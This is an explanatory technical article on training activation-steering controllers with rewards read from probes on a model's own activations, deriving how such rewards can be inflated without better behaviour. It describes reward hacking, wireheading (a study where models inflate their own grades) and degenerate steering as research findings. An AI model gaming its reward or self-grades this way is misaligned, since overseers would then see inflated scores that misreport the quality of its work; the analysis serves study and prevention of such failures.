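# Reinforcement learning that steers a language model toward a reward read from its own activations: reward hacking and degenerate steering

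## How a steering policy and an activation reward work

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. People usually choose the alteration and its strength by trial and error, but reinforcement learning can choose them instead. It adjusts a system step by step to raise a numerical score called the reward. The reward may come from a human rating, a program that checks the answer, or the same activations that the steering alters. In the last case, the steering can affect the reward directly as well as through the text.

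Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on a language model whose weights it keeps fixed. It adds a small second network, called a controller. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the controller takes the model's internal state at one layer and adds some amount of a "politeness" direction to it. The model then produces the next token from the altered state. When the reply is complete, a politeness probe gives it a score between 0 and 1. The probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal state instead of the words. Training adjusts the controller to make high scores more common. For example, when a customer asks where her refund is, the assistant answers "It went out on Tuesday" before training. After training, if all goes well, it answers "Thank you for waiting. Your refund went out on Tuesday, and I'm sorry for the delay."

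A *steering policy* is the rule a controller learns for which directions to add, where to add them and how strongly. An *activation reward* is a training reward that comes from activations. Published experiments rarely combine the two.

### Activations, steering vectors, probes and features

An *activation* is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes at a given layer and token position. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, worked among others with GPT-2-XL, where the list has 1,600 entries. Layers do not overwrite one another. Each adds its output to a running vector at every token position, the *residual stream*, for which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

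h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Δ_attention + Δ_feedforward

Here ℓ is the layer index. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term transforms the vector at the current position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because later layers only add to the sum, a vector inserted at layer 12 is still part of it at layer 20, unless a layer in between adds its opposite.

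A *steering vector* is a direction that someone adds to activations in order to change what the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the *steering strength*, also called magnitude. Turner and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts to obtain v: they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the second activation from the first. The standard recipe, as Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, set it out, averages over many examples. For politeness one would collect polite and rude replies to the same questions, average the activations within each group, and take the difference. Addition changes the length of an activation as well as its direction, so Chen and colleagues also use a rotation, spherical linear interpolation, which turns the activation toward the target and keeps its length.

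Researchers usually set α by grid search. They generate steered texts at a range of values, have people or another language model grade the texts, and use the best value for all inputs. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure and proposes a method that instead computes the strength at each token, as the inner product of the current activation with a learned vector. This already amounts to a simple steering policy, though its training uses next-token prediction on example completions, without a reward.

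A *probe* reads a property from activations. The commonest kind is a logistic regression,

p = σ(w·h + b)

where the weights w and the offset b come from labelled examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, recount how the method spread through studies that tried to recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Whether the model uses it is a further question, and Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, note that the stronger claim needs an intervention: change the representation and see whether behaviour changes with it.

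Hsu and colleagues take their steering vectors directly from probes, so v in the steering formula and w in the probe formula may be the same vector up to scale. If they are, adding more of v to an activation that the probe reads raises the score by arithmetic alone.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) offers a whole dictionary of directions at once. It is a small network that re-expresses an activation as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

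f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),  h ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the entries in f, so few features are active at a time. Each *SAE feature* has its own direction, which is a column of W_dec, and often a readable label. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) mentions "code syntax" and "flattery". Adding a feature's column to the activation steers the model like any other steering vector. In the paper's method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), a one-layer adapter takes in the activation and outputs a number for every feature. Positive numbers amplify features, negative numbers suppress them, and a learned threshold sets small values to zero, so most features are unchanged. The SAE's decoder converts the result into a single correction to the residual stream.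 A politeness controller of this type might turn up a feature for apologies and turn down one for commands, and an engineer could look up which features it had changed.

### The policy-gradient update

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which for a language model are tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) started with the language model itself as the policy, fitted a reward model to human judgements, then trained the policy to raise that reward. Later work kept this scheme. A policy gradient is one way to train the policy in the last step.

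1. Sample several replies to the same prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each reply.
3. Subtract the average score, so that every reply has a positive or negative *advantage*.
4. Nudge the trainable numbers so that the token choices in above-average replies become more likely and those in below-average replies less likely. Then sample again.

Say the politeness probe gives four replies 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, and the advantages are +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) writes the update as

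∇J = E[a(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)],  a(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x)

where x is the prompt, y a reply, r its reward and b the average reward for that prompt. The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the change to the trainable numbers that would most increase the probability of reply y. The advantage fixes how far to go that way, or whether to go the other way. GRPO, a widely used variant which Chen and colleagues describe, also divides each advantage by the spread of the scores. If all the replies earn the same score, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

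The update uses a reply's score but not the reason for it, so it reinforces a reply that scored 0.9 because it was gracious as strongly as one that scored 0.9 because of a quirk in the probe.

Designs differ in which parameters training can change. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trains one steering vector per layer, all starting at zero, and keeps every other weight fixed. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, fit a separate vector for each position in the reply and add it just before the matrix that produces the logits. Their method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), repeats this optimisation for every new prompt. Ferrao and colleagues train the FSRL adapter on a fixed set of paired responses, one preferred and one rejected, with a loss that pushes the preferred response's average log-probability per token above the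 rejected one's by a set margin. Despite FSRL's name, this training involves no fresh sampling and no scoring.

### Three arrangements

Experiments on steering and activation rewards differ in what they train and in whose activations they read.

**A separate controller steers a frozen model.** The politeness example uses this design, as do FSRL and MISVO. FSRL learns from preference pairs and MISVO from an external evaluator that grades the finished reply, so both are relevant to learned steering but neither tests an activation reward. If a designer adds a probe at or after the layer where the controller writes, the probe's reading includes the added vector. A probe at an earlier layer is affected by the steering only through the words the model has already produced.

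**Training changes the model's own weights, and the reward comes from that model's current activations.** There is no controller. The model writes a reply, the probe reads the activations that the same model computes for it, and the update changes the model. The reward is r = p(h_θ(x, y)), where θ is the weights being trained. Because the activations depend on θ, the same sentence can get a reward of 0.5 one week and 0.9 the next.

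**Training changes the model's own weights, and the reward comes from a *frozen copy*.** The model writes a reply, and a second model with fixed weights, usually the state in which training began, processes the finished text. The probe p is applied to the second model's activations h_0, so the reward for reply y to prompt x is r = p(h_0(x, y)). Training can therefore change the reward only by changing the text. Prasad and colleagues used this arrangement to reduce false claims in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. When a monitoring probe flags a doubtful claim, the model must maintain, retract or correct it, and reward probes score the attempt using the base model's activations. Their experiment uses an activation reward but no learned steering vector. Because the trained model started as the base model, the same probes can also run on the trained model's activations, and the researchers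 use them after training to pick the best of several candidate replies.

A steering policy can also be combined with a frozen, unsteered copy of the model. The steered model writes the reply, and the probe is applied to the unsteered copy's activations as it processes that reply.

A frozen *copy* of the model is easy to confuse with a frozen *probe*. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies models that learn to bluff under reinforcement learning, compares two logistic-regression probes on the residual stream. It fits one on the original model and applies it unchanged to every later checkpoint, and it refits the other at each checkpoint. Both probes read activations from the changing model. Freezing a probe fixes only the classifier, so a live-activation reward can still use one.

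### Reward hacking, degenerate steering and KL divergence

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) builds a test around familiar routes to it in ordinary reward models: longer answers, numbered lists and a positive tone can all earn marks for a wrong answer. (The "activation reward model" of that title is a judge, a language model steered with a few examples, and its score is the probability that it answers "Yes". It takes no reading from the activations of the model under training.)

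Detecting hacking in the politeness case requires a second measure of politeness that does not use the probe. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) includes a suitable one in its instructions to a language-model judge, which rates how polite a request would sound to a typical recipient on a scale from −2 to +2 and counts +0.75 or more as polite. Thanks, apologies and softened phrasing raise the rating, while bare commands and blame lower it. The word "please" raises it in the middle of a sentence but lowers it at the start of a command. If the probe's score climbs from 0.6 to 0.98 while the judge's rating stays at zero, the controller has raised the score without making the request more polite.

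*Degenerate steering* earns a high reward but makes the text incoherent, repetitive or useless, as in "Thank you, thank you kindly, thank you so kindly thank you". Entesari and colleagues use "oversteering" for a closely related failure, in which steering drives activations away from those the model naturally produces and so distorts its token probabilities. Degenerate steering and reward hacking often occur together, but either can occur alone. It would be reward hacking alone if the assistant still gave its curt answer about Tuesday in perfect English while the probe's score was 0.98. Forty sincere-sounding apologies that never mention the refund would be degenerate steering alone, because a reader could fairly call them polite.

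*KL divergence* measures how far the steered model's token probabilities lie from the original model's. At one position, with q_i for the steered probability of token i and p_i for the original one,

KL = Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i)

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. If the original model puts 0.9 on "now" and 0.1 on "please", and steering makes them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.51 in natural logarithms. For a whole reply, the divergence is the sum of the values at each position, averaged over replies that the steered model writes. Training often subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so moving away from the original helps a policy only if the reward rises by more than the penalty. KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is good, so it alone can't distinguish a model that has become more polite from one that babbles.

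### How experimenters measure fluency

*Perplexity* captures how predictable a text is to some language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_{<t}))

with T the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely ones. The natural scorer for steered text is the unsteered model, since it has the same vocabulary and habits but lacks the added vector. Some experimenters use another model; Turner and colleagues scored their steered texts with a version of GPT-3, and figures from different scorers are not comparable.

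Low perplexity can be a misleading sign of fluency. The total negative log-probability under the unsteered model, averaged over texts that the steered model writes, equals the KL divergence plus the steered model's entropy (the spread of its choices). Steering that collapses onto one stock phrase reduces this entropy and can give the text a lower perplexity than normal prose. Each repetition also makes the next one easier to predict.

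A measure of *repetition* catches that case. One simple version is the share of runs of n consecutive words that duplicate an earlier run. "Thank you thank you thank you" contains five two-word runs, only two of them distinct, so its repetition rate is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Nonsense that never repeats a run scores 0, so this measure misses it.

To measure whether text makes sense, experimenters use a *judge's rating*, usually from another language model. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) prints its judge's full instructions. The judge sees the question and the answer and rates coherence from 0 to 100, where 0 is text that isn't even valid English, 50 is rambling, and 100 is an answer that shows a clear grasp of the question. The instructions separate coherence from correctness, so a completely incorrect answer may still score 100. They also require an answer that scores 100 to be free of hallucinations,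 which is hard to reconcile with that rule and leaves the judge some discretion in scoring a fluent falsehood.

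## Why an activation reward can be raised without better behaviour

Suppose the politeness probe reads activations at the same layer where the controller adds a vector. The score then depends on both the words of the reply and the added vector. A short derivation shows how much the vector alone can raise the score.

### A score that grows with strength

Take the probe's raw output, before σ is applied:

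r(α) = w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

The bracket on the right is the score of the unsteered activation. The last term is what the controller adds, and it doesn't depend on h or on the words. If w·v is 0.8, a strength of 10 adds 8 to the score and a strength of 1,000 adds 800. The score has no maximum in α, so a policy that maximises it pushes α to whatever limit the system has, whether that is a cap in the code, the largest number the hardware can store, or the end of training.

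Policy-gradient training learns to raise the score this way only if the strength differs among the replies it compares. If the controller uses a strength of 4 on all four replies to a prompt, every score and the average rise by 3.2, so the advantages don't change. But suppose the controller samples strengths around a mean, as policies commonly do to explore, and draws 3, 4, 4 and 5 for four equally polite replies. The advantages are then −0.8, 0, 0 and +0.8. The update makes strengths near 5 more likely, which raises the mean for the next round. The average push on the mean is proportional to w·v, and is the same at a mean of 4,000 as at 4. Differentiating the score with respect to the controller's parameters gives the same slope without sampling.

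Early in training, the controller may well make the replies more polite. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed steering whose strength is set by people rather than learned from a reward. In their simplified model of a transformer, the probability of the target concept in the output follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α grows, rising and then flattening. The raw probe score rises linearly with α. The score and the politeness of the replies can therefore increase together at first, but once the curve flattens, only the score keeps rising.

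### Scores that level off

A designer can instead use p = σ(r), which squeezes the raw score r into the range 0 to 1. The slope of p with respect to the steering strength α is p(1 − p)(w·v). If w·v = 0.8, the slope is 0.2 at p = 0.5 and 0.016 at p = 0.98. When r reaches 10, the slope is about 0.00004, so the reward has effectively stopped pushing α up.

The slope never becomes negative, however, so the reward never pushes the strength back down after an overshoot. For an activation with a raw score of zero, a strength of 5 gives p = 0.982 and a strength of 50 gives 1.000. If one large update moves the controller from 5 to 50, the text may become incoherent, but the reward will not fall.

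GRPO can also restore the training signal when scores are nearly tied, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores. Four replies with scores of 0.9991, 0.9992, 0.9993 and 0.9994 get advantages from about −1.3 to +1.3, which are ordinary sizes. If the small differences in score come from strength, training continues to raise it.

### A cost for changing the text

The usual remedy is to subtract a multiple λ of the KL divergence. For small strengths the divergence at one token is close to ½κα², where κ is its curvature along v, a quantity that Entesari and colleagues compute from the Fisher information of the token probabilities. The controller then maximises

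J(α) = α(w·v) − ½λκα²

The slope, w·v − λκα, is zero at

α* = w·v / (λκ)

With w·v = 0.8 and κ = 0.02, setting λ = 1 gives α* = 40. The formula's KL at that strength is ½ × 0.02 × 1,600, or 16 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). If the formula still held at that strength, the tokens sampled from the steered model would be, on a geometric average, about nine million times as probable under that model as under the original. Raising the penalty tenfold, to λ = 10, gives α* = 4 and 0.16 nats. The KL at the optimum is inversely proportional to the square of λ, so setting λ too low by a factor of ten makes the KL a hundred times too high.

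The figure of 16 nats is nominal because the square law holds only near zero. Entesari and colleagues prove that the law's estimate matches the true divergence for small vectors, and point out that neither bounds the other for larger ones. To see the difference, suppose a vocabulary has two words, and the original model gives "now" a probability of 0.9 and "please" 0.1. Steering raises the logit of "please" by 0.47 per unit of strength, which makes κ equal to 0.02.

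| Strength α | Score gained | KL by the square law | Exact KL | Net score at λ = 10, exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.33 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 1.44 | 2.10 | −11.4 |
| 40 | 32 | 16 | 2.30 | 9.0 |

The exact KL is more than twice the estimate at a strength of 4, but only about a seventh of the estimate at 40. It cannot exceed 2.30, the natural logarithm of 1/0.1, because at that value the steered model writes "please" every time. The linear score has no upper limit, so with λ = 10 the net score peaks near α = 2, falls, starts rising again near 12, and exceeds its first peak beyond about 30. With λ = 1 the net score has no peak, and the α* of 40 exists only because of the approximation. Under the heavier penalty, training that starts at zero and takes small steps could settle at the first peak, but a single jump past 12 would make the strength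 grow without limit.

Real transformers have the same kind of ceiling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that under very strong steering at a middle layer, normalisation makes the logits depend only on v and not on the prompt. The model's error in predicting ordinary text then stops growing, and they observed this plateau in the models they tested. Since the original model gives every token some probability, the KL for a given prompt levels off too. No fixed λ, however large, can then cap a linear score. A saturating score combined with a KL penalty works better, because the penalty corrects an overshoot over the range where the score is flat and the penalty is still rising.

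The KL penalty also leaves some steering directions unconstrained. Entesari and colleagues note that a vector that raises every logit by the same amount leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so it incurs no penalty. If a probe is sensitive to such a vector, the controller can raise the score indefinitely while the customer receives the same reply. The formula for J implies milder cases. At the optimum, the net reward from a direction is (w·v)²/(2λκ), so a policy that can choose among directions gains most from those that change the probe's score a lot and the text very little. The penalty protects fluency, but it also favours reward hacking that is hard to see in the text.

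### Where the probe reads

If the probe reads the same layer that the controller steers, the controller can get a falsely high score in two ways. It can set the score directly by changing the activations the probe reads, or it can make the model produce words that the probe wrongly scores as polite.

Moving the probe to a later layer seems to help, since attention and feed-forward steps lie between the two. But the residual stream carries the added vector forward. At a later layer with probe weights w′ the raw score is

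r = w′·(h′ + αv + R(α)) + b′

where h′ is what the activation would have been without steering and R(α) is everything the layers in between change in response to it. Each layer normalises its input before using it, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that R(α) therefore stays bounded. At large strengths the layers in between cannot cancel αv, and the slope of the score approaches w′·v. The direct route closes only if w′ is perpendicular to everything the controller can add, and even then R(α) can lift the score by some limited amount. A probe placed after a normalisation step reads a vector of roughly fixed length, so its score has a finite maximum and behaves more like the squeezed score.

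Prasad and colleagues computed the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the model that processes only the finished text. The model being trained therefore can't raise the reward by changing its own activations without changing its text, but it can still produce text that scores higher without behaving better. Stock phrases of thanks may score as highly as real courtesy, and the probe may not give sensible scores to babble unlike any of its training examples.

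### Control over one's own reward

*Wireheading* is the name for manipulating the measurement that produces a reward instead of doing what the measurement is for. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat it as a special case of reward hacking and prove when it is the best policy. Their agent acts repeatedly, observes a reward between 0 and 1 after each action, and discounts a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ below 1. The proof rests on three assumptions:

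1. One action, a_w, produces an observed reward of 1 on average, whatever the state of the world.
2. Actions that influence the reward only by doing the task produce at most r_task on average, and r_task is less than 1.
3. The action a_w is available in every state.

Under these conditions the optimal policy always chooses a_w over the task. Choosing a_w forever earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. Doing the task once and acting optimally afterwards earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r_task, which is positive. For example, if γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.7, always choosing a_w earns 10, while doing the task once earns at most 9.7.

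For a probe at the steered layer, a_w is a very high steering strength. A squeezed score approaches 1 without reaching it, so the first assumption holds only approximately, but the proof still works if the reward is slightly below 1. In the numerical example, an observed reward above 0.97 in every state is enough. Using a frozen copy removes a_w. Replies that get a falsely high score from the frozen probe are still reward hacking, but the lemma doesn't cover them.

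The lemma describes the best policy, but training may not find it. Africa and Ting therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. In the first condition, the reward was an external grade for the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but this grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same self-grading prompt, so any difference between them comes from whether the model's grade determined the reward.

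When Llama's own grades on summaries were its reward, that reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external grading. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward, so more than half of the gap was overconfidence that control over the reward cannot explain. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and near zero or negative otherwise. Mistral still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so wireheading does not always stop a model from doing the task.

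The manipulation in this experiment was simply writing a high number, with no steering vector or activation reward involved. As with the controller that draws its strength at random, the grade was sampled, here as part of the model's output, so the update could directly make high grades more likely.

### Over-optimising a proxy

When the reward is read from a frozen copy of the model, the policy can still raise it by changing the text it writes, and this route has been studied for longer. An ordinary reward model is built much like a probe on a frozen copy. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as w·h + b, where h is a vector of features that the reward model computes from the prompt and the finished reply. Research on such rewards involves no steering vectors, but it shows what happens when a policy is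 optimised strongly against a fixed, imperfect reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. They let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. Then they optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

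best-of-n: R = d(a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − c·log d)

The constant a governs the early gain and c the later decline, and c was smaller for larger proxies. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2c) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

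Gao and colleagues traced the damage to different forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random error in the proxy makes selection favour replies that score well by chance, but well-behaved noise alone only slows the gain in true quality. They blamed the fall in true quality mainly on replies outside the range of the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds. A controller that adds αv to the probe's input causes the same problem in activations, since a large α produces vectors unlike any in the probe's training data. A proxy may also reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, as thanks accompany politeness. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate the proxy deliberately and cautioned against extrapolating to models that could.

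*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. FSRL's training on preference pairs is one such method, so the lack of an explicit reward does not guarantee that it avoids the problem.

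Whether a KL penalty is enough to prevent reward hacking depends on how often the proxy reward makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the proxy reward into true utility and error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL close to zero and no more utility than the original model. To raise the average reward by about c, such a policy gives a probability of about c/t to replies whose error exceeds t. The KL shrinks towards zero as t grows, while the gain stays at about c. Kwa and colleagues add that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure. If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises utility without bound. The reward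 models they tested looked light-tailed. Using the best adversarial text they could find in one reply out of a hundred would have required a KL of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.026. Steering at the probe's own layer does not depend on such rare replies, because a large steering strength produces the extreme value directly.

How much optimisation a proxy can bear also depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a gain in true reward that scales roughly as

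√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of preference comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the permitted KL. Once K exceeds about log M, further movement risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6, so by the formula alone, five hundred times the data buys about 40 per cent more gain. Their experiments selected or reweighted sampled replies and trained no policy. If the law carried over to probes, one with a few hundred labelled examples would support only a small KL budget.

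Over-optimisation was still a problem in 2026. Ono and colleagues attribute much of it to advantages with the wrong sign, which make an update reinforce a reply that it should discourage. They therefore calculate how far the reward weights w would have to move to change the sign of a reply's advantage, and give less weight to replies for which a small move is enough. For reply j this distance is |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖, where A_j is the advantage and h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The measure suits errors in reading text, but it would miss a controller that adds w directly to the activations. When equally polite replies differ only in how much of w the controller added, the distance takes its largest possible value, ‖w‖, so the method treats the false advantages as the most reliable.

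### When the argument fails

The derivation holds only if the policy controls the steering strength. If an engineer fixes both the strength and the direction and steers at every token, every reply gains the same added score, which cancels out when the advantages are computed. Fixing only the strength limits the false gain but doesn't remove it. A policy that can still choose any direction of length 1 can add at most α‖w‖ to the raw score, which it does by steering along the probe's direction. If the policy can choose only when to steer, it scores highest by steering at every position the probe reads.

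The reward grows linearly with α because the probe has the linear form w·h + b. A probe could instead score an activation by its closeness to the average activation of polite replies. As α increases, that score rises until h + αv is as close to the average as v can bring it, then falls. The controller could still score well by bringing the activation close to that average while the reply remained curt.

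These arguments are about where optimisation leads if it continues. A short run that starts at zero steering strength and takes small steps may end while the score and politeness are still rising together. If the same controller is trained for longer on the same reward, the two may stop rising together.

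## What steering strength does to text when people set it

Most published work on steering strength uses sweeps, which test a series of preset values. These sweeps involve neither a learned steering policy nor an activation reward, but they cover the strengths that the politeness controller would pass through if its reward kept pushing α up, and they measure what happens to the replies.

### Why most words become likelier and then rarer

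Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of α on single words as well as on whole concepts. In their simplified model, each concept is a set of words, each context contains words from one concept only, and the model has learned the next-word probabilities of its training data exactly. The steering vector is the usual difference of averages. Every token z then has a score M(z), which is its average log-probability after contexts that express the target concept minus its average log-probability after contexts that don't. These assumptions imply that steering multiplies each token's original probability by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the results to sum to 1:

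p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ_z′ p(z′ | c) · e^(αM(z′))

Here c is the context. As α increases, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the tokens the steered model chooses at that strength. That average rises with α, because steering shifts probability toward tokens with a high M, and it eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. Tokens with the highest M therefore keep gaining probability, and tokens with the lowest M lose it throughout. The probability of every other token peaks once, at a lower strength for words outside the target concept than for words inside it.

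For example, take a vocabulary of three words, "Tuesday", "please" and "thank", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength α | "Tuesday" | "please" | "thank" | Polite words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 5 | below 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |

The last column follows the S-shaped curve that the theory predicts for a whole concept. From α = 2 onwards, most of the gain comes from one word displacing the others, although the column alone suggests steady progress towards politeness. The probability of "please" peaks just below α = 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that α has a usable range, where the target words are already likely and the probabilities have not yet collapsed onto a few of them. They suggest choosing α separately for each prompt because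 the peaks lie at different strengths in different contexts.

Their third result concerns the steered model's cross-entropy on ordinary text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Near zero strength it grows as

ΔCE ≈ ½α² · Var(M)

with the variance taken over the tokens that the unsteered model would choose and averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone, so steering in either direction makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the loss.

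### How well real models fit the theory

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and sycophancy. Across models, the probabilities of individual tokens rose and then fell as steering strength increased, and a few tokens dominated at high strength. With α at 200, the ten most likely next tokens under steering towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The theory predicts that the dominant tokens are those with the highest M, which held at the final layer but not generally at middle layers. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off.

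The evidence for the S-shaped concept curve was weaker. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. They call the prediction "partially verified" and report that it failed most often for steering at early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. In some runs, a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the concept curve fell. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, part of the curve's early rise was spurious because the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Stricter instructions removed most of the spurious rise.

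Under the original instructions, the judge had to answer yes if the text contained any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so "thank thank thank" would count as polite. The curve therefore shows how often concept words appear, but not whether the replies are usable.

### Grading the whole reply

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours in five groups: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock personas such as pirates, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They built each steering vector from 5 prompts that elicited the behaviour and 5 that elicited its opposite or neutral text, with 20 questions per prompt. They varied the steering coefficient from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 on the target behaviour, coherence and relevance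 to the question, and the full evaluation used 1,000 prompts per behaviour.

Trait expression rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, kept increasing with stronger steering. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, against about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. If those averages include the high coefficients, they understate the coherence and relevance possible at a well-chosen strength.

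The paper is less clear about which behaviours tolerate steering. It reports that the highest peaks in the sweep are among personas and formatting habits, and that personality traits peak lower. But in its comparison with prompting, personality traits have an average trait score of 90.8 and personas 67.1. This inconsistency doesn't affect the rise and fall, which appears in all five groups.

Bas and Novak also tried to predict from the vector itself how well a behaviour would steer. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the trait score (r = −0.045 over 50 behaviours). The number of examples did matter. For "vegan", the persona they plot, vectors built from more examples kept improving up to higher coefficients than vectors built from few.

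*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a finer sweep. The paper is about a new model with a separate input for control signals, but for comparison it also reports tests of ordinary steering vectors on three open models of about 3 billion parameters. The tests covered 12 strengths and 100 concepts, with 10 instructions per concept. GPT-5.6 Luna gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The quality figures below are the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency scores, which is zero if either is zero. A strength of 1 adds the steering direction at the size of the concept's largest activation in the training examples.

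| Strength | SmolLM3-3B: concept / quality | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: concept / quality | Pythia-2.8B-SFT: concept / quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 / 1.71 | 0.29 / 1.77 | 0.28 / 1.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 / 1.59 | 0.33 / 1.77 | 0.82 / 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.96 / 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 1.02 / 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.24 | 1.07 / 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.27 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.06 | 1.11 / 0.03 |

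Extreme steering can destroy the property it was meant to add. On SmolLM3, as steering strength increases, the concept score rises to 0.92 and then falls back to about its unsteered level, by which point quality is almost zero. A second kind of vector, fitted as a linear probe, ended lower still on the same model, at 0.13 for the concept and 0.09 for quality.

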